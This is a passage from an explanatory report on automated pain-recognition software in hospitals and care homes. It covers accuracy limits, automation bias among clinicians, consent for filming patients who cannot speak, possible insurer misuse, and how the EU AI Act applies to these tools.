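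The assumed accuracy of 80% is slightly higher than one laboratory study achieved. *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues, 2026) used skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen to detect pain from electric shocks. Its published figures imply that the best model recognised 76% of the painful clips and 78% of the painless ones. Those results come from 12 volunteers in a laboratory, and patients on a ward would probably be harder to classify.

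Low scores are wrong less often, in only 4 of 68 cases on the first ward, but the errors may fall on the same people each time. In the American cancer study, the face model was nearly always right about some patients and nearly always wrong about others. A man who rarely shows pain could therefore be missed at every check. Checking more often would not help him, and it would produce more false alarms, about 32 a day on the first ward if staff checked everyone twice a day.

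A hospital could also make matters worse by requiring staff to keep treating a patient until the score falls. A sedative may lower the score as effectively as a painkiller, because it relaxes the face and slows the pulse. Kyprakis and colleagues cite evidence that sedation can already hide uncontrolled pain in patients with a breathing tube.

### When the score contradicts the patient

Some developers also want to assess patients who can speak. *Towards an AI-Empowered Multimodal Pain Assessment Tool for Cancer-Related Pain* (Kamsteeg, 2025) describes a planned phone app that would estimate cancer pain from the face and voice. Kamsteeg showed 11 Dutch oncologists a clickable prototype and then interviewed them about the app.

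Maria, an invented patient, has had back pain for nine years. She rates it 7, but she is sitting calmly and the app shows 2. Her doctor may believe her, or may treat the 2 as objective and the 7 as an opinion. A doctor wary of prescribing opioids has a reason to prefer the 2. The next doctor may suspect her of exaggerating if both numbers go into her record, and will not know that she reported severe pain if only the 2 does.

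People with chronic pain are the most exposed to this because they often look calm. In the American pain clinic that filmed patients before and after injections, facial scores had almost no relation to the patients' own pain ratings. A low score is therefore little help in judging whether someone like Maria is in pain.

Even without software, clinicians often score patients' pain lower than the patients do, as the emergency department study found. Nobody has yet documented an automated score having the same effect, but some oncologists in Kamsteeg's study hoped for something close to it. One said that two patients who seem to the doctor to be in about equal pain may rate it 7 and 3, and that a model without this subjectivity could be very helpful. The same oncologist thought the app might eventually replace the patient's rating if research showed it to be at least as reliable. Another feared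 that doctors would start telling patients "you're not telling the truth at all", which he called condescending.

### Clinicians who defer to software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have measured it in several areas of medicine. In *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled earlier studies and found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

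*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays, each with a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

These studies did not involve pain scores, so their figures may not apply to them. A nurse who has looked after a resident for years may be harder to sway than a radiologist with an unfamiliar image. But the radiologist can check the image again, while a nurse with a non-speaking patient may have nothing decisive to check the score against. Care homes also rely heavily on less experienced staff, and in the X-ray test the less experienced participants were the most easily misled.

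Regulators authorise PainChek and the PMD-200 as adjuncts, expecting clinicians to overrule bad scores, but the X-ray test suggests that automation bias will keep many from doing so. Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead staff to stop responding. Nurses on the same ward could ignore alarms yet still take a low score as a reason not to check a patient.

### Other patients, other cameras

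Developers often test pain recognition systems on people unlike the patients they have in mind. Kyprakis and colleagues stress the needs of patients who cannot speak, but their 65 volunteers were 29 years old on average. Their model was also meant to locate the pain, but its F1 score for telling a shock to the arm from one to the hand was 0.55, when guessing gives about 0.5. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia project to develop facial pain software for infants, people with dementia and intubated patients. The researcher demonstrates the idea by putting a hand in ice, and the software has not yet been tested in clinics.

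There is good evidence that these tools perform worse in new groups of patients. EDi Pain did far worse among emergency patients than in the shoulder archive, and in London hospitals PainChek detected pain at rest much less often than two observer scales did. No study has shown how often staff use a product on people its maker excludes. Staff could easily do this by accident, since PainChek's exclusions include stroke and Parkinson's disease, and a carer may not know a new resident's full history.

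A change of equipment can have the same effect. In the San Diego study of children, a different room and camera angle reduced a classifier's accuracy to nearly that of guessing. When a care home replaces its phones, the lens, the resolution and the automatic brightening of faces change. A software update could also make the program slightly more sensitive to a lowered brow. If that raised a resident's PainChek total from 6 to 7, her category would change from no pain to mild pain although nothing about her had changed. Staff could not tell unless the maker told them or someone tested the old and new versions on the same recordings.

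### Filming people who cannot consent

PainChek films a resident for three seconds, but a system that monitored pain all day would also record washing, dressing, visitors, other patients and staff. The faces in these recordings could reveal people's identity, sex, approximate age and sometimes illness. This harm has been predicted but not documented, though medical data leaks often enough to take it seriously. Processing the video on the phone, as Bilous and colleagues propose for rehabilitation at home, reduces the risk because no footage has to leave the device.

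The patients who would benefit most from automated pain recognition usually cannot consent to it. A relative or legal representative decides for them, based on what they would have wanted. A daughter may reasonably sign a form for her mother, but the form does not settle what to do if her mother turns away from the camera or is frightened by it. Staff could treat such behaviour as a refusal and assess her without the camera. This is easy with a three-second video, but she has no practical way to refuse a camera fixed to the wall.

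Once recordings or scores exist, an insurer could use them to check a disability claim, and an employer could use them to see which workers are hurt. Neither use is documented for pain recognition software, but people have long wanted a way to test honesty, so Prkachin and Hammal had reason to warn against building lie detectors.

A low score would be poor evidence of fraud, as a second illustrative calculation shows. Suppose 90 of 100 people who claim for back pain really have it, and the software is again right 80% of the time in both groups. It would give low scores to 18 honest claimants and 8 dishonest ones, so 69% of the people with low scores would be honest. The result would probably be worse for chronic pain, because no system has shown 80% sensitivity for it.

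### What clinicians ask for

In a survey by Cascella and colleagues, 68% of physicians and 57% of nurses said they would use an automatic pain assessment tool. Another 32% of nurses answered "perhaps" and 11% said no. Nurses would probably do most of the assessments, so their hesitation matters more than the 65% of all respondents who would use the tool. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and professional networks and could not calculate a response rate. People interested in the technology were probably more likely to answer.

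The 26 pain specialists in the second part of the study rated each statement from 0 to 6, and only ratings of 5 or 6 counted as agreement. A statement needed 75% agreement to pass, which meant at least 20 specialists. The table shows some of the results related to safety.

| Statement | Agreement | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients must know that staff are using AI, and know its limits | 96.2% | Yes |
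| Clinical use must include training | 96.2% | Yes |
| Researchers must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and run regular audits | 92.3% | Yes |
| Systems should combine body signals, speech, face and clinical data | 84.6% | Yes |
| Systems must grade pain, not just detect it | 76.9% | Yes |
| Real-time monitoring helps staff and patients | 76.9% | Yes |
| The technology can improve treatment | 73.1% | No |

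The last two rows differ by a single vote, which is too little to conclude that the experts trust monitoring but doubt its effect on treatment. They clearly agreed more on the precautions than on the benefits. Two of the precautions are hard to meet. A patient with advanced dementia cannot understand an explanation of the software's limits, and current systems are worst at grading pain, as the five-class results on BioVid show.

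In Kamsteeg's interviews, seven of the 11 oncologists considered the app useful if research proved it accurate, three had reservations and one expected little use. All would use it in addition to talking with the patient. They liked the idea of seeing how pain changed between appointments, because patients at home do not always call when it gets worse.

Their biggest practical worry was alerts. Two of them asked who would deal with all the messages, and one of the two called this the greatest challenge. Another feared that doctors would treat pain that would have passed on its own. They also doubted that the app would record the right moments. One expected that a patient in a real pain crisis would never read a text aloud to a phone, which would make the patient's pain look milder than it is. Another feared that people would open the app only when their pain was bad, which would make it look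 worse than it is.

These are opinions about a prototype, and the oncologists may have been more polite because Kamsteeg belonged to the team developing it. Only two patients had taken part by the time she finished, and she left out their answers. The study therefore lacks the views of patients on being scored this way, though they would be most affected if the scores replaced their own reports.

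### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act permits other emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and whoever uses it must inform the people concerned. These rules mostly don't cover pain recognition, because one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this.

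The distinction fits poorly with the IASP definition, under which pain is both a sensory and an emotional experience. It could matter in a workplace, where an employer who filmed warehouse staff to find out who was in pain could argue that the ban does not apply. The employer would still face data protection law, which restricts the use of health data, and the Act's high-risk rules for systems that monitor workers' behaviour. The Act also lists software that sets prices or assesses risk in life and health insurance as high-risk, but it is less clear that this covers a private insurer that uses a pain score to check a claim.

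The recital does not exempt every pain system either. The Iranian recovery-room system adjusts its pain score for the emotion it infers from the face, so it would probably count as emotion recognition in Europe, even though it reports pain.

Software sold for assessing patients' pain is normally a medical device. The EU's AI Act treats a device as high-risk if an outside body has to check it before sale, which depends on its class under the medical device rules. The duties for high-risk devices include managing risks, using representative data, keeping logs and designing the product for human oversight. The oversight rule requires that users be able to recognise automation bias. The Act covers companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so PainChek in Australia and Medasense in Israel are not exempt.

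These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emotion recognition and insurance pricing. Devices already on sale by the relevant date come under the rules only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

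Under the exception for older devices, a company that retrains its software on a more diverse group of patients may trigger the full set of duties, while a competitor that leaves an old model unchanged does not.

Lawmakers have also argued over whether the duties should apply to medical devices at all. In early 2026, members of two European Parliament committees proposed moving devices to Section B of the Act's first annex, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, replied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the same checks would continue under the medical device rules, without a duplicate procedure.

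The amended Act moved machinery to Section B, but it also requires the European Commission to write the main AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. If medical devices were moved with a similar clause, MedTech Europe's argument would be fairly convincing. Without one, makers of pain software could lose the explicit duties on representative data and human oversight, which address the weaknesses documented in pain recognition.

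Lawmakers kept AI-enabled medical devices in the high-risk category, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, but gave the Commission power to limit duplicate duties. The Commission must specify these limits by August 2027 without lowering the overall level of protection.

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to reform the medical device rules, which would make the same move to Section B. Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The reform is not yet law, so the August 2028 date stands for now.

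### The comparison with present care

Refusing to use these systems can also harm patients, because those who cannot speak depend on assessments that are often poor or missing. Kyprakis and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of patients on ventilators have unrelieved moderate to severe pain. The estimate is uncertain because it has to rely on observers, on patients well enough to point to a number, or on memories afterwards, but even half that figure would be serious. The Scottish care services that piloted PainChek had no documented pain assessments beforehand. The observer scales that staff use instead also have faults. In the American nursing home study, PainChek gave more repeatable results than the Abbey scale.

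Poor recognition is only part of the problem, because software that detects more pain would not help if nobody has time to respond. Kamsteeg notes that more than a third of people with cancer have moderate to severe pain at some point in their illness, although experts agree that doctors could treat most of it well with existing methods. Most of these patients can speak, and the oncologists in her account blamed undertreatment on short appointments, changing staff and patients who wait too long to call.

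A fair test therefore compares the software with what staff do now and counts both missed pain and false alarms. On the illustrative ward with 20 patients in pain, suppose that staff without software notice 10 of them and wrongly suspect pain in 8 others. The software finds 16 and raises 16 false alarms, so it detects six more patients in pain but raises eight more false alarms.

Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what staff do after an alarm. If a nurse speaks to the patient, checks for an infection or an awkward position and then decides what to do, eight extra visits are worth making to find six people whose pain would have gone unnoticed. If every alarm leads straight to an opioid, 16 people receive a drug they did not need, twice as many as if staff had treated everyone they suspected of being in pain. The software also misses some people in pain, so if staff stop looking at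 patients with low scores, they may overlook some of the ten they would have noticed by themselves.
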